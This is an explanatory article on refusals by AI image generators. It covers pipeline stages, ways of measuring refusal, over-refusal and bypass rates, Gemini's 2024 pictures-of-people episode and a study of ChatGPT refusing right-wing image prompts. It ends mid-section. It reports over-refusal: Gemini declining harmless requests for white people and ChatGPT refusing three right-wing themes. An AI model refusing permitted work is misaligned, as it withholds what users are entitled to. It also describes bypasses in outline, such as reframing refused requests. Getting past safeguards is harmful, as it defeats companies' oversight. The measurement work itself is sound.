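# Refusals by AI image generators: how consistent they are and how they are bypassed

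## How image generators refuse and how refusals are counted

An AI image generator is a model, or a product built on one, that makes or edits pictures from a written request. The prompt is that request plus any picture the user uploads with it. OpenAI offers a generator in its chatbot ChatGPT, Google in Gemini and xAI in Grok. Smaller firms such as Black Forest Labs and Stability AI sell access to their models and publish some for download. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products alone, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

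Companies that run AI image generators set rules about what the generators may draw. The rules commonly cover sexual images of real people, gore and hateful content, and some companies' rules also cover politicians. A refusal is a response that contains no usable image because of such a rule. Generators sometimes refuse requests that the rules allow, which is called over-refusal. Some users get refused content anyway by changing how or where they ask, which is called a bypass. Critics have accused the same companies of over-refusing, of allowing bypasses, and of treating some people or opinions more strictly than others. Testing any of these complaints requires counting refusals, and the count depends on which parts of a service can refuse and what the user receives when they do.

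### From the prompt to the picture

When a user asks a chatbot for a photograph of a named senator in handcuffs, the prompt first reaches a chat model, the language model that also answers ordinary questions. It may decline in a sentence or two of text. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document from September 2026, describes policy checks by a language model at this stage, before the image model receives anything.

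When it launched image generation in GPT-4o, OpenAI (2025) measured the effect of the chat model's refusals. It built an automatic test from thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to make the system break its rules. With only the filters on prompts and finished images, 95.5% of the results stayed within policy. Adding the chat model's refusals raised that to 97.1%, but the score for not refusing permitted requests fell from 94.1% to 85.6%. The refusals therefore removed about a third of the remaining violations and more than doubled the rate of over-refusal, at least on these adversarial conversations.

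If the chat model accepts the request, an input filter checks the prompt before an image is generated. OpenAI's filter is a second model that examines text and uploaded pictures and can assess them together. This matters for editing because a harmless photograph and a harmless-looking sentence can together produce a harmful edit.

Many services also reword the prompt. OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation* says the chat model "will automatically revise your prompt for improved performance", and developers can read the revised text afterwards. Rewording can also serve as moderation. OpenAI's older model DALL-E 3 rewrote prompts for safety and quality, and Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) found in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election* that the rewriting removed politicians' names. Newer systems can move further from the user's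 words. The "thinking mode" described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) can search the web and turn a basic prompt into a researched picture. Services differ in whether they rewrite or filter first, so an input filter may examine the user's own words, the reworded version or both.

The image model then generates the picture. Developers can make it safer by removing explicit pictures from its training data, by further training that removes certain concepts, or by steering it away from those concepts during generation. These methods don't produce a refusal message. A model that can't depict something draws something else instead, so safety training tends to result in a softened or altered picture. Some image models have none of these safeguards and will attempt any prompt they receive.

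The last stage is the output filter, which checks the finished image before the user sees it. It can catch problems that the earlier stages could not detect, such as a nude figure generated from an innocent prompt. However, it has less evidence of what the user intended unless it also receives the prompt.

### What the user sees

A chat model that declines usually gives some kind of reason. An input filter quickly returns an error. An output filter returns an error or a completely black picture after the full wait. Ordinary users can't see that a prompt has been rewritten. They may get a picture of an anonymous man in handcuffs and assume the model is weak.

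Companies give developers more detail. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide explains that the error for a blocked request can include a label showing whether the block occurred at the input, the output or an unknown stage, plus a broad category such as harassment or violence. The guide also advises developers to keep the message to end users generic, so users of an app built on the model may see the same sentence whichever filter acted. Black Forest Labs' *Why is my prompt getting moderated?* describes two statuses, "Request Moderated" for a prompt blocked before processing and "Content Moderated" for a blocked result.

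When a filter blocks a prompt or an image, Google sends the developer's program a code for the block. But according to Google Cloud, when the Gemini model itself declines, it usually answers in text, and the code is "STOP", the ordinary signal for a finished answer. A script that looks only for block codes would therefore count that refusal as a success.

Sometimes an image generator returns nothing for a tester to classify. In *Empty response from Imagen 3 with status 200*, a post on Google's developer forum, ApsidD described asking Imagen 3 for a meeting of two unnamed presidents and getting a response that reported success but contained no image. Google's ImageFX website produced an image from the same prompt. In *API Issue*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user says that a request for several images can return fewer, with no reason given for the missing ones. These individual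 complaints don't show how common the problem is, but a tester who ignored such cases would miscount refusals.

Researchers therefore need a separate rule for counting refusals from each service. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of prompts that look harmful but are not, counted error messages from Imagen 3 and from DALL-E 3's programming interface as refusals. For ChatGPT, it searched the replies for keywords. It counted blacked-out pictures for FLUX1.1-Pro, a Black Forest Labs model, and images flagged by a separate safety checker for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Stability AI's downloadable model. Each rule can miscount refusals. A keyword search misses a refusal in unexpected wording, and an error message may report a billing fault or an overloaded server.

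### The same model in different products

The stages a request passes through depend on how it is sent. Developers can use a programming interface, or API, to send requests from their own software instead of the chatbot. OpenAI offers two APIs for images. One sends the prompt straight to the image model, while the other sends it first to a chat model, which can decline the request or reword the prompt. The filters on prompts and results apply to both.

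Developers can also adjust the filters. OpenAI has a standard setting and a less restrictive one. Developers using Google's Imagen can set the level of filtering and block pictures of people altogether, according to Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings*. Black Forest Labs gives FLUX a safety tolerance scale from 0 (strictest) to 5, with 2 as the default, so FLUX has no single refusal rate. Cheng and colleagues set the tolerance to its lowest level, and a test at the default might have found fewer refusals.

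Cheng and colleagues found that, with DALL-E 3, ChatGPT refused harmless prompts far more often than the API did. The chat product might be expected to be stricter because anyone can use it, including children. But users in the *API Issue* thread report the reverse for OpenAI's 2026 model gpt-image-2, with the API rejecting pictures that ChatGPT will draw. Reports from a handful of annoyed developers are weak evidence, and another participant, who uses only the API, had not had the problem. Still, the direction of the gap could differ between models and from year to year.

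The third case is a model with downloadable weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computer, without a chat model or company filter to block requests. A safety checker may come with the download, but the person running the model can leave it off. Even with a checker switched on, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large refused almost nothing in OVERT. Its checker compares each picture with a fixed list of unsafe concepts, most of them sexual, and lets much else through. Stability AI's hosted service, by contrast, rejects some prompts before generating a picture.

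OpenAI retired DALL-E 3 on May 12, 2026 and shut down its successor, gpt-image-1, on October 23. Tests of those models from 2024 and 2025 are still good evidence of how OpenAI behaved then, but nobody can rerun them.

### Four outcomes

Between a refusal and the requested picture lie two other possibilities. The senator in handcuffs could produce any of these:

- refusal: no usable image, only a message, an error or a black rectangle;
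- partial compliance: an image with the disputed element removed, softened or turned into a cartoon, such as a stranger in handcuffs or a comic drawing of the senator;
- an unrelated image: a courthouse, say, with nobody in it;
- full compliance: a realistic picture of that senator in handcuffs.

The boundaries between these categories are unclear. A weak resemblance to the senator might be deliberate or the result of poor drawing, and an unrelated image might come from excessive prompt rewriting or from a model that cannot handle the scene. Full compliance is not necessarily harmful, since a service should comply fully with a harmless prompt.

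Published refusal rates vary depending on whether testers count partial compliance and unrelated images as refusals. Suppose a tester sends 100 prompts and gets 20 refusals, 30 partly compliant images, 10 unrelated images and 40 fully compliant images. The refusal rate is 20% if only the outright refusals count, and 60% if the partly compliant and unrelated images count too.

| What the tester counts as a refusal | Calculation | Refusal rate |
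|---|---|---|
| Only responses without a usable image | 20 / 100 | 20% |
| Those, plus partial compliance | 50 / 100 | 50% |
| Those, plus partial compliance and unrelated images | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Only responses without a usable image, with partial compliance left out of the test | 20 / 70 | 29% |

In real tests, too, the refusal rate depends on what counts as a refusal. For its September 2026 system card, OpenAI sent the GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst model prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. The service blocked 21.9% of them, returned a safe image for 77.0% and showed an unsafe image for 1.09%. OpenAI therefore refused about a fifth of the prompts if only blocks count, or 98.9% if safe images count too. Those safe images may include softened versions of the request, unrelated pictures, or faithful pictures that turned out to break no rule. The service blocked 89.1% of prompts for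 sexual content and drew a safe picture for 10.4%, while for political content it blocked 9.2% and drew a safe picture for 90.4%. Unsafe images got through at similar rates in the two categories, 0.52% and 0.35% respectively, so the low block rate alone is not evidence that OpenAI barely polices political images.

Cheng and colleagues count a response as a refusal only if it contains no image or a fully masked one. For harmful prompts, they separately report a "safe response rate", which counts both refusals and images that their judges found harmless. On those prompts, DALL-E 3's API had a refusal rate of 57.2% and a safe response rate of 67.4%.

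### Rates and their denominators

The refusal rate is the simplest measure:

$$\text{refusal rate} = \frac{\text{requests refused}}{\text{requests sent}}$$

It has little meaning without a description of the requests. A rate of 22% on prompts built to break the rules and a rate of 22% on everyday prompts would describe very different services. Over-refusal needs a narrower denominator:

$$\text{over-refusal rate} = \frac{\text{allowed requests refused}}{\text{allowed requests sent}}$$

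Testers and companies may differ on which requests should be allowed. OVERT, for instance, treats educational use of copyrighted works as harmless, but acknowledges that some companies may prefer not to generate any copyrighted material. The benchmark would count such a company's refusal as an error even though it followed the company's own policy.

For bypasses the measure is

$$\text{bypass success rate} = \frac{\text{attempts that return an image showing the refused content}}{\text{attempts made}}$$

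A bypass succeeds only if the service returns an image and the image shows the prohibited content. Tests that check only whether an image came back overstate the success rate, because a reworded request often gets past the filter but produces something tame. The tester should also confirm that the service refuses the direct request, since otherwise there is nothing to bypass. The reported rate also depends on whether a study counts attempts or prompts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p = 0.1$ and ten attempts per prompt, a study that counts attempts would report 10%, while a study that counts a prompt as "broken" after any success would report about 65% for the same service.

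### Small samples and mistaken judges

Image models are partly random, so the same prompt gives different pictures on different tries, and an output filter may pass one and block the next. A single trial per prompt cannot show whether a refusal comes from a firm rule or from chance. Repeated trials can, but they do not replace a wide range of prompts. Greene and colleagues sent the same 400 prompts, which came from 200 headlines, to each service every week for 18 weeks, for a total of 7,200 requests per service. This gives a great deal of evidence about change over time, but the variety of political prompts is still limited to those 400.

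For a refusal rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent prompts, the usual 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 20 refusals in 100 prompts, the margin of error is nearly 8 percentage points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 28%. The formula does not work when a test finds no cases. A common rule of thumb then is to set the upper limit at about $3/n$.

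For extremist content, OpenAI reports unsafe images for 0.00% of prompts with the new model and 2.56% with the previous one. These percentages fit a test of 39 prompts, in which 2.56% would be one image. Even with no unsafe images from 39 prompts, the true rate could be about 7%. OpenAI notes that no category had a statistically significant change in the share of unsafe images shown.

A person or a model must also judge what each image shows. People do this slowly and disagree about hard cases, such as whether a face is recognisable. Most large tests therefore use a model judge, an AI model that labels images harmful or harmless. Cheng and colleagues used three (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pixtral 12B) and took the majority vote. If each judge erred on 10% of images and their errors were independent, the majority would err on 2.8%. Judges trained on similar data probably make many of the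 same mistakes, so the real gain is likely smaller.

Judging whether an image is harmful can also require knowing the prompt. An image of a driving licence may look harmless to a judge who does not know that the prompt asked for a real person's record. Cheng and colleagues therefore gave their judges the prompt along with the image, but this may lead a judge to label a harmless image harmful because of its prompt.

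Errors do the most damage when the thing counted is rare. If a true share $t$ of images is harmful, and the judge flags a share $s$ of the harmful images and a share $f$ of the harmless ones, the measured share is

$$st + f(1-t)$$

If 1% of images are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the measured share is 1.9%. That is nearly double the true share, and more than half of the flagged images are harmless. OpenAI's figure of 1.09% for unsafe images shown is in this range, and the company warns that its automatic labels may contain errors. The measured share can also be too low, because a judge that resembles the service's own output filter will tend to miss the harmful images that the filter missed.

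### Three senses of consistency

People who call a generator "inconsistent" can mean three things, each of which needs a different test: it responds differently to the same request at different times, it responds differently to equivalent requests about different people or views, or the company doesn't follow its stated policy.

For the same request over time, a tester repeats the prompts and compares the two sets of blocks. The overlap of blocks is

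$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{prompts blocked in both tests}}{\text{prompts blocked in at least one}}$$

It leaves out the prompts that passed both times, which would otherwise dominate the result. The same formula can compare two services. Greene and colleagues found that OpenAI and Stability AI made the same decision on 74% of requests, but their figure for agreement on blocks was only 0.10. They describe this figure as the conditional probability that one service blocks a prompt given that the other did, but their published block rates fit the overlap formula instead. The conditional probabilities would be about 0.17 and 0.20, depending on which service's blocks are taken as given.

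Overlap has a weakness of its own, because two services that each blocked 90% of prompts at random would overlap by 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for such accidents:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of identical decisions, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two block rates, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. OpenAI blocked 17% of the requests and Stability AI 15%, so chance alone predicts 73% agreement. The observed 74% gives a kappa of about 0.03, barely better than chance. StarryAI, a smaller service in the study, blocked no requests, so it matched OpenAI on the 83% that OpenAI allowed, with a kappa of exactly 0. For comparison, OpenAI's decisions on the original prompts and on lightly reworded versions give a kappa of roughly 0.29, assuming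 it blocked both versions at its overall rate.

To test whether a service treats people or views alike, testers use matched prompts, which are identical except for one feature, such as the politician, party or group named. Statisticians look only at the pairs that get different answers, because the rest give no evidence of a difference in treatment. Suppose a tester sends 100 pairs, and the service refuses only the version about politician A in 12 pairs and only the version about politician B in 3. The refusal rates differ by nine percentage points, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time if the service treated the two alike. A gap between matched prompts shows unequal treatment but not its cause, because the prompts can differ in more than their wording. Politician A may be a candidate covered by a special election rule, or may appear in so many news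 photographs that the model draws a better likeness, which the output filter then catches.

Checking a service's behaviour against its stated policy requires only one prompt, a written rule and a judgment about what the rule requires. That judgment is often the least reliable part because companies write their rules broadly. A service can also be consistent in one way and inconsistent in another. If it refused a random fifth of all requests, it would treat all politicians alike on average but might answer the same request differently each time. A service that refused every picture of every politician, week after week, would still violate its policy if it had published a promise to allow satire.

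## Google's Gemini and its pictures of people, 2024

In early February 2024 Google added image generation to Gemini, the chatbot formerly called Bard. About three weeks later Google stopped Gemini from generating any pictures of people, because users had shown that the chatbot drew historical figures with the wrong ethnicity and sometimes refused to draw white people. The best source on what went wrong is Google's own explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), a blog post by a senior vice president. It describes two separate faults, only one of which would appear in a count of refusals.

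### Three weeks in February

The complaints started with pictures of ordinary people. 9to5Google, a technology news site, traced the complaints to a post on X showing requests for pictures of an Australian, an American, a British and a German woman. All four requests produced women with darker skin. Jack Krawczyk, a product director for Gemini, pointed out that this was not incorrect.

The historical pictures were harder to defend. *Google Gemini temporarily halts AI-generated images of humans amid uproar* (Tom's Guide) reports that on February 21 users began sharing images of Nazi soldiers with black skin. A Washington Post report carried by the Anchorage Daily News (2024) describes a viral post in which a request for a portrait of a Founding Father returned a Native American man, a Black man, an Asian man and another dark-skinned man, all in colonial dress. The same account posted a Black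 Viking and a female pope. The Viking is less clearly an error, since there is archaeological evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain.

Other users got different results. Before the shutdown, a Post reporter asked Gemini for pictures of an engineer, a teacher and a handsome man, among others, and got white people. When the Daily Dot asked for the Founding Fathers, Gemini drew several white men and one man of colour.

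The most detailed report of refusals is Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures*. Its reporters made the first two comparisons below, and X users posted the others.

| Request | Response for white people | Response for other groups |
|---|---|---|
| One person | Refusal | Black: refusal, with an offer of pictures celebrating Black people's achievements |
| A group's achievements | Refusal | Black, Native American and Asian: pictures |
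| A family | Refusal | Black: a picture |
| A scientist | Refusal | Black and Hispanic: a picture |

The plain request for a Black person also failed, so the failures were not limited to white people. The comparison of achievements is also a doubtful test of image generation, because Gemini may have retrieved existing photographs. The pictures of Black people showed Barack Obama, Maya Angelou and other real people, and Google had tuned Gemini not to draw real people.

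These prompts are matched, but people posted the striking ones after seeing the results. If a tester chose six pairs in advance and Gemini refused only the white version each time, a result that one-sided would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. Pairs collected from social media can't give a refusal rate, however many there are. Gizmodo reported that Gemini refused requests for pictures of white people "at times" rather than always.

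Google admitted on February 21 that Gemini was "missing the mark." The next day it paused pictures of people and promised an improved version "soon," in a statement quoted by Fortune (2024). Six months later, in August 2024, Google's *New in Gemini* announced that paying subscribers could make pictures of people again, starting in English, with a newer model called Imagen 3. The company cited technical improvements, better evaluation sets and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. It still barred photorealistic images of identifiable people and depictions of minors. By October everyone could use Imagen 3, but only subscribers could make pictures of people, as PetaPixel's *Google's Powerful AI Image Generator is Now Available on Gemini* (2024) reported, and free users got that feature later.

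### The problem Google was trying to fix

When a prompt doesn't specify a person's ethnicity or sex, an image model picks whatever its training pictures make most likely. Those pictures come largely from American and European websites. In a 2023 Bloomberg analysis quoted by Brookings, Stable Diffusion drew chief executives as white men, criminals as dark-skinned men, and few women as doctors or judges. The Washington Post asked a later version, Stable Diffusion XL, for pictures of a person receiving social services. The model exaggerated a real disparity by drawing only non-white people, although 63% of food stamp recipients in the United States were white.

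A company can rebalance the training data, which is slow and expensive, or correct the results afterwards. OpenAI did the latter in July 2022, when it announced a system-level change to make the people in DALL-E's images more diverse when the user had not specified race or gender.

One way to do this is to rewrite the user's prompt. Kayser-Bril's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* describes a test by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems. In March and April 2024 it generated 8,700 pictures of German candidates for the European Parliament with DALL-E 3, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion XL, using four harmless, gender-neutral prompts in English and German. DALL-E 3's API let the testers read the rewritten prompts. A seven-word request for the politician Martin Häusling at dinner with staff became a paragraph about a middle-aged Caucasian man dining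 with a Black woman, a Middle Eastern woman, a South Asian man and a Hispanic man.

The rewriting did not remove the stereotypes. The generators still showed female politicians as young, white and thin, and gave some women headscarves based only on their names. Kayser-Bril made these observations by browsing the images, because automatic labels for race and age seemed too unreliable. Forty pictures, under half a percent of the total, failed without explanation, but almost all of those prompts were in German.

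### Two faults

The first fault Raghavan identified was in how Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people for requests such as football players or someone walking a dog. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". By Raghavan's standard, a request for a specific type of person, or for people in a particular historical setting, should get an accurate picture. Gemini did not refuse to portray the Founding Fathers, but its portraits did not meet that standard because it treated their ethnicity as open, as it would a dog walker's.

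Google didn't say what the "tuning" was. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of its ethical AI team, told the Post that Google might have added random ethnic terms to prompts, or generated more pictures than it showed and put those of people with darker skin first. The first method would be much like DALL-E 3's rewriting. But in the Häusling example, the rewriting kept the main figure white and varied only the unnamed companions, so rewriting can take context into account.

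Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured how much accuracy falls when image generators are told to show diverse people. They tested two other generators because the pause prevented a test of Gemini. They assembled 756 groups of participants in historical events, used Wikipedia to label each group's race or gender, and requested pictures with and without the diversity instruction. One of their scores for race measures how often each of seven categories is correctly present or absent, and random guessing would score 50%. DALL-E 3 scored 64.9% without the instruction and about 56.5% with it. Stable Diffusion fell from 63.7% to 60.8% or 58.6%, depending on the wording of the instruction.

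Both generators did poorly on historical accuracy even without a diversity instruction. When the researchers added retrieved facts about who had taken part, DALL-E 3 scored 68.6% and 69.5% with the two diversity instructions, better than with no instruction. Google's aim was therefore compatible with historical accuracy, provided that the system checked the context first.

The second fault was excessive caution, which led to over-refusal. Raghavan wrote that the model "became way more cautious than we intended" over time and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive. When a model refuses to draw a white family but draws a Black one, it also handles equivalent requests unequally. If the caution grew after the launch, the same prompt could have worked one week and failed the next, but Google gave no dates.

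The faults made each other worse. A user whose picture showed people of an unexpected ethnicity would naturally ask again and specify "white", and Gemini sometimes refused such requests.

### Political bias or a badly tested correction

Elon Musk and the psychologist Jordan Peterson accused Google of pushing a pro-diversity bias into the product. Brussels Signal (2024) wrote that the language model appeared to insert diversity "quotas" into requests. The Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* rejects the critics' view. It recounts an earlier accusation of this kind, a memo in which the Google engineer James Damore alleged "reverse discrimination" in the company's diversity programmes.

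The competing explanation is that Google made a reasonable correction but tested it badly. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that Gemini's responses had "shown bias" and were "completely unacceptable", according to an NPR report on Michigan Public (2024). He promised better launch procedures, evaluations and red-teaming, which is consistent with a testing failure, though a company would probably promise the same after almost any embarrassment.

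The historical pictures look more like the result of a correction applied without regard to context, since a Black Nazi soldier serves no obvious political purpose. The pictures in the viral Founding Fathers post could also have been produced without a rule against white people. If a service chose one of five ethnic groups, including white, at random for each picture, a set of four pictures would contain no white person 41% of the time.

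General caution doesn't explain why Gemini refused requests for "white" people more readily than requests for "Black" people. Gemini's reply to Fox Business said it was hesitant to celebrate white people's achievements because the media had historically favoured them. That sounds political, but a chat model's stated reason is generated text and may not describe what caused the refusal. The model may instead have learned to associate requests specifically for white people with racist material.

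Several kinds of evidence could help to decide between the two readings:

- Repeated matched prompts would show whether Gemini really refused one group more often, and by how much.
- Requests for samurai or Zulu warriors would show whether the variety measure also added white people where they didn't belong. A correction designed only to offset a mostly white default might not, so this result alone would not establish a political motive.
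- Google's instructions to the model and its pre-launch test results would show whether staff knew about the errors and released the feature anyway.

Google published no refusal rates by group and did not say how many prompts the variety measure affected. It also kept the tuning and the test results private, and outsiders can no longer test the February 2024 version. Political preferences and poor testing could both have contributed.

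### Google's newer models

Krawczyk said in February 2024 that Google would keep showing a range of people for open-ended prompts, but its later models mostly don't. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) sent four neutral prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic", to Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (also known as Nano Banana) 400 times each. A face classifier labelled 95.9% of the 1,600 people white and none Black or Asian. For OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, it labelled 96.9% white.

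Balestri used the API, and the Gemini app could add variety that the API does not. However, Harvard College describes a student thesis in which Nano Banana in Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 in ChatGPT mostly produced a young white man for "a human". Both tests produced mostly white people, but 94% of Balestri's Gemini pictures showed women.

More specific prompts gave similar results. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) used Google's Imagen 4 Fast to make 100 images for each of 150 occupations, places and surnames, and compared them with US census data. Their model judge labelled someone as Black in only 172 of the images. Whenever the real share of Black people was above 5%, the share in the images was lower, including for people from Baltimore. The judge was less reliable for Hispanic people, whom human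 raters often labelled white.

Image generators still rewrite users' prompts. Companies have used this to make pictures more diverse, but it can also make them more stereotyped. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) examined how Imagen 4 and two OpenAI systems revised prompts for everyday scenes in 31 combinations of language and place. The revisions changed American scenes least and added stereotyped details to many non-Western ones. The researchers then gave original and revised prompts from one of the OpenAI systems to two image models that don't rewrite prompts, and concluded that the revision itself introduced stereotypes.

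Gemini's refusals to depict white people had almost disappeared in the closest recent test. Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Physiognomy Revisited*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash Image to edit 1,002 AI-generated faces so that the person looked Hispanic, Black, white or Asian, and also gay or straight. It refused 5 of 8,016 requests, and so at most about 0.25% of those naming white people. OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini refused about 24%, more often for Asian and Hispanic identities than for Black or white ones. A request counted as refused only after five failed tries, so a single try might fail more often.

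Overcaution persists, but it varies greatly between Google's models. Imagen 4 returned a picture for all 8,960 of Urman and colleagues' prompts within five retries. Nano Banana 2, released in February 2026, returned nothing for 21.2% of requests in a test by Dai, Liu and colleagues (*IMPLICIT-Bench*, 2026), and for 44.0% of those in the race category. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 failed on 0.3% of requests overall. Some of the failed prompts asked for people "described" by their outlook or social position, so Nano Banana 2 may have processed them as requests for text. Dai and colleagues count the failures as refusals but don't break them down by the ethnic group named, so their results can't show whether the model treats groups equally.

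## A study of ChatGPT's images of left-wing and right-wing views

In *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025) asked ChatGPT to draw each of 19 political themes from a left-wing, a right-wing and a general perspective. They ran the test at about the same time as the February 2024 complaints about Gemini, but used a fixed list of themes, while the complaints rested on examples that users posted because the results were striking. ChatGPT refused 3 of the 57 requests, all for the right-wing view. The researchers treat the refusals as part of a wider leftward lean, which they also measured with a survey, essays and the pictures that ChatGPT did draw.

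### A survey and 19 themes

The themes come from the Pew Research Center's Political Typology Quiz, which is based on a 2021 survey and sorts Americans into nine political groups. Motoki and colleagues first had GPT-4, the language model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT, take the quiz as an average American, an average left-wing American and an average right-wing American. Because language models answer somewhat randomly, the researchers ran the quiz 200 times per role and shuffled the questions each time. The averages settled after about 100 runs.

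They then compared these answers with those of Pew's real respondents. They classed respondents as left-wing if they rated Joe Biden at 70 or more out of 100 and Donald Trump at 15 or less, and as right-wing if they did the reverse. Across 19 quiz items, they measured how much the "average" answers rose and fell with the left-wing ones. The slope was 0.752 for GPT-4's average American but only 0.447 for the real one. With right-wing answers, both slopes were close to zero. Motoki and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's average American is further left than the real one.

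The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks from the two slopes alone. Their standard errors are 0.164 and 0.070, so if we treat the estimates as independent, the gap is about 1.7 standard errors, a little short of the usual threshold of 2. Left-wing answers also explained 63% of the variation in the real average and 54% in GPT-4's version.

For the second test, GPT-4 reduced each question to a neutral theme of at most five words, such as "Racial disparities in society". It then wrote 20 one-paragraph essays on each theme from each of the three perspectives. For each theme, this gave 400 pairs of a general and a left-wing essay, and 400 pairs of a general and a right-wing essay. RoBERTa, an older language model trained to judge whether one text implies another, scored the similarity of each pair.

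The general essays were closer to the left-wing essays on 13 themes, closer to the right-wing essays on 4, and equally close to both on 2. They were closer to the left-wing essays by the widest margin on the size of government and offensive speech. They were closer to the right-wing essays on American military supremacy and on whether the United States is superior to other countries. On 4 themes, including trade and corporate profits, the average scores for the two sides differed by 0.01 or less.

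### How the pictures compared

The picture test used ChatGPT's website, where GPT-4 wrote a prompt and passed it to the image model DALL-E 3. The researchers requested one picture per theme and perspective, each in a new chat. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images, then scored how similar each theme's general picture was to the left-wing and right-wing ones. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 scored the similarity of the prompts that ChatGPT had sent to DALL-E 3 in the same way.

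On average, the left-wing pictures scored 24 to 27 percentage points higher than the right-wing ones, depending on the judge. The direction and size of the gap varied with the theme, as these two examples show:

| Judge | Government services: general picture's similarity to left-wing / right-wing | Military supremacy: general picture's similarity to left-wing / right-wing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 75% / 30% | 20% / 85% |
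| GPT-4 | 85% / 20% | 40% / 70% |
| Gemini Pro | 80% / 20% | 70% / 50% |

For government services, the general and left-wing pictures were colourful scenes of a government in harmony with its people. The right-wing picture was a sombre black-and-white scene of an oppressive government and a poor population. For military supremacy, the general and right-wing pictures showed aircraft carriers and advanced fighter jets, while the left-wing picture showed a mechanical Grim Reaper and people protesting for peace.

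In both cases, the general picture resembled whichever political picture was favourable to the subject. A generator that draws most subjects favourably would look left-wing on public services and right-wing on the armed forces even if it had no political lean on either. Two themes are too few to establish that ChatGPT does this, but it would help explain why the lean changes direction.

The scores also come from a small set of pictures, with only one per request. All three judges assessed those same pictures or the prompts behind them, so their agreement doesn't make up for the small sample. Motoki and colleagues list the uploaded pictures in the order general, left-wing, right-wing. If they always used that order, a judge that tends to score the first comparison higher would add to the leftward lean. That tendency can't explain every result, since GPT-4V scored the right-wing picture 65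 points higher than the left-wing one on military supremacy.

### Three refusals

ChatGPT refused to draw a right-wing perspective on racial and ethnic equality, racial disparities, and the acceptance of transgender people. It drew the left-wing and general perspectives on all three themes, and the right-wing perspective on the other 16. When the researchers asked why it had refused, it answered that such a picture could "propagate stereotypes, misinformation, or bias". It did draw a milder right-wing view of each of the three themes, and the researchers used those pictures in the comparison above. The right-wing set is therefore slightly milder than the left-wing set, which may have reduced the measured gap.

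ChatGPT refused 3 of the 19 right-wing requests (16%) and none of the 19 left-wing ones. With so few requests, the true refusal rate for left-wing views could also be as high as about 16%. The two sides got different answers on only three themes, and in each case ChatGPT refused the right-wing request. If chance alone decided which side was refused, all three refusals would fall on the same side 25% of the time.

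According to the abstract, ChatGPT "repeatedly refused" such content, but the paper doesn't report how many times each request was tried. The number matters because refusals can be due to chance. When the Oversight Board tested text models in 2026, as discussed below, Gemini 3 Pro refused three of five identical requests for a flyer criticising China's president, Xi Jinping. If ChatGPT was similarly inconsistent in 2024, it might have drawn the original right-wing pictures on a second attempt, and the milder wording might have made no difference.

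Press coverage made the finding sound broader. In *Scientists reveal ChatGPT's left-wing bias*, published on the psychology news site PsyPost, Dolan (2025) wrote that ChatGPT "often refuses" to generate content with conservative perspectives, but ChatGPT fulfilled 84% of the right-wing requests in the picture test.

### What the withheld pictures contained

A refused picture might have been offensive, so Motoki and colleagues wanted to see what ChatGPT had withheld. They obtained right-wing pictures on all three themes by reframing the request. ChatGPT described each picture before drawing it:

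- For racial equality, it described the American flag, a bald eagle and a diverse group of people holding a debate in a setting like a legislature.
- For racial disparities, the themes were individual responsibility and criticism of welfare policy, perhaps with hard-working people on one side and people dependent on government aid on the other.
- For transgender acceptance, it described a conservative rally in a town square. Some placards supported traditional gender roles and stressed biological differences, while others questioned the pace of social change. The crowd was varied and engaged in earnest discussion.

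The researchers found nothing in the pictures that could justify a refusal, and no slurs or incitement to violence in the descriptions. This was their own judgment. They don't cite an OpenAI rule that they checked the pictures against, so the study doesn't show whether the pictures complied with the company's policy at the time.

The pictures of the eagle and the rally would be hard to object to under almost any policy. The welfare picture is harder to judge because the description doesn't give anyone's race. If all the hard workers were white and all the aid recipients were Black, the picture would repeat a racial stereotype, one of the harms ChatGPT had mentioned.

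These pictures are also an imperfect substitute for the refused ones, because the reframed request may have led ChatGPT to design something tamer than it would have drawn the first time. But the original request was for an artistic representation of a theme. It specified nothing offensive and left the contents to ChatGPT, which could have chosen the flag and the eagle then too. Over-refusal is therefore the most likely description of what happened, at least for racial equality and transgender acceptance.

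### From unequal refusals to political bias

Over-refusing one side more than the other is unequal treatment. A preference for left-wing views could have caused the three refusals, but several other mechanisms would produce the same result.

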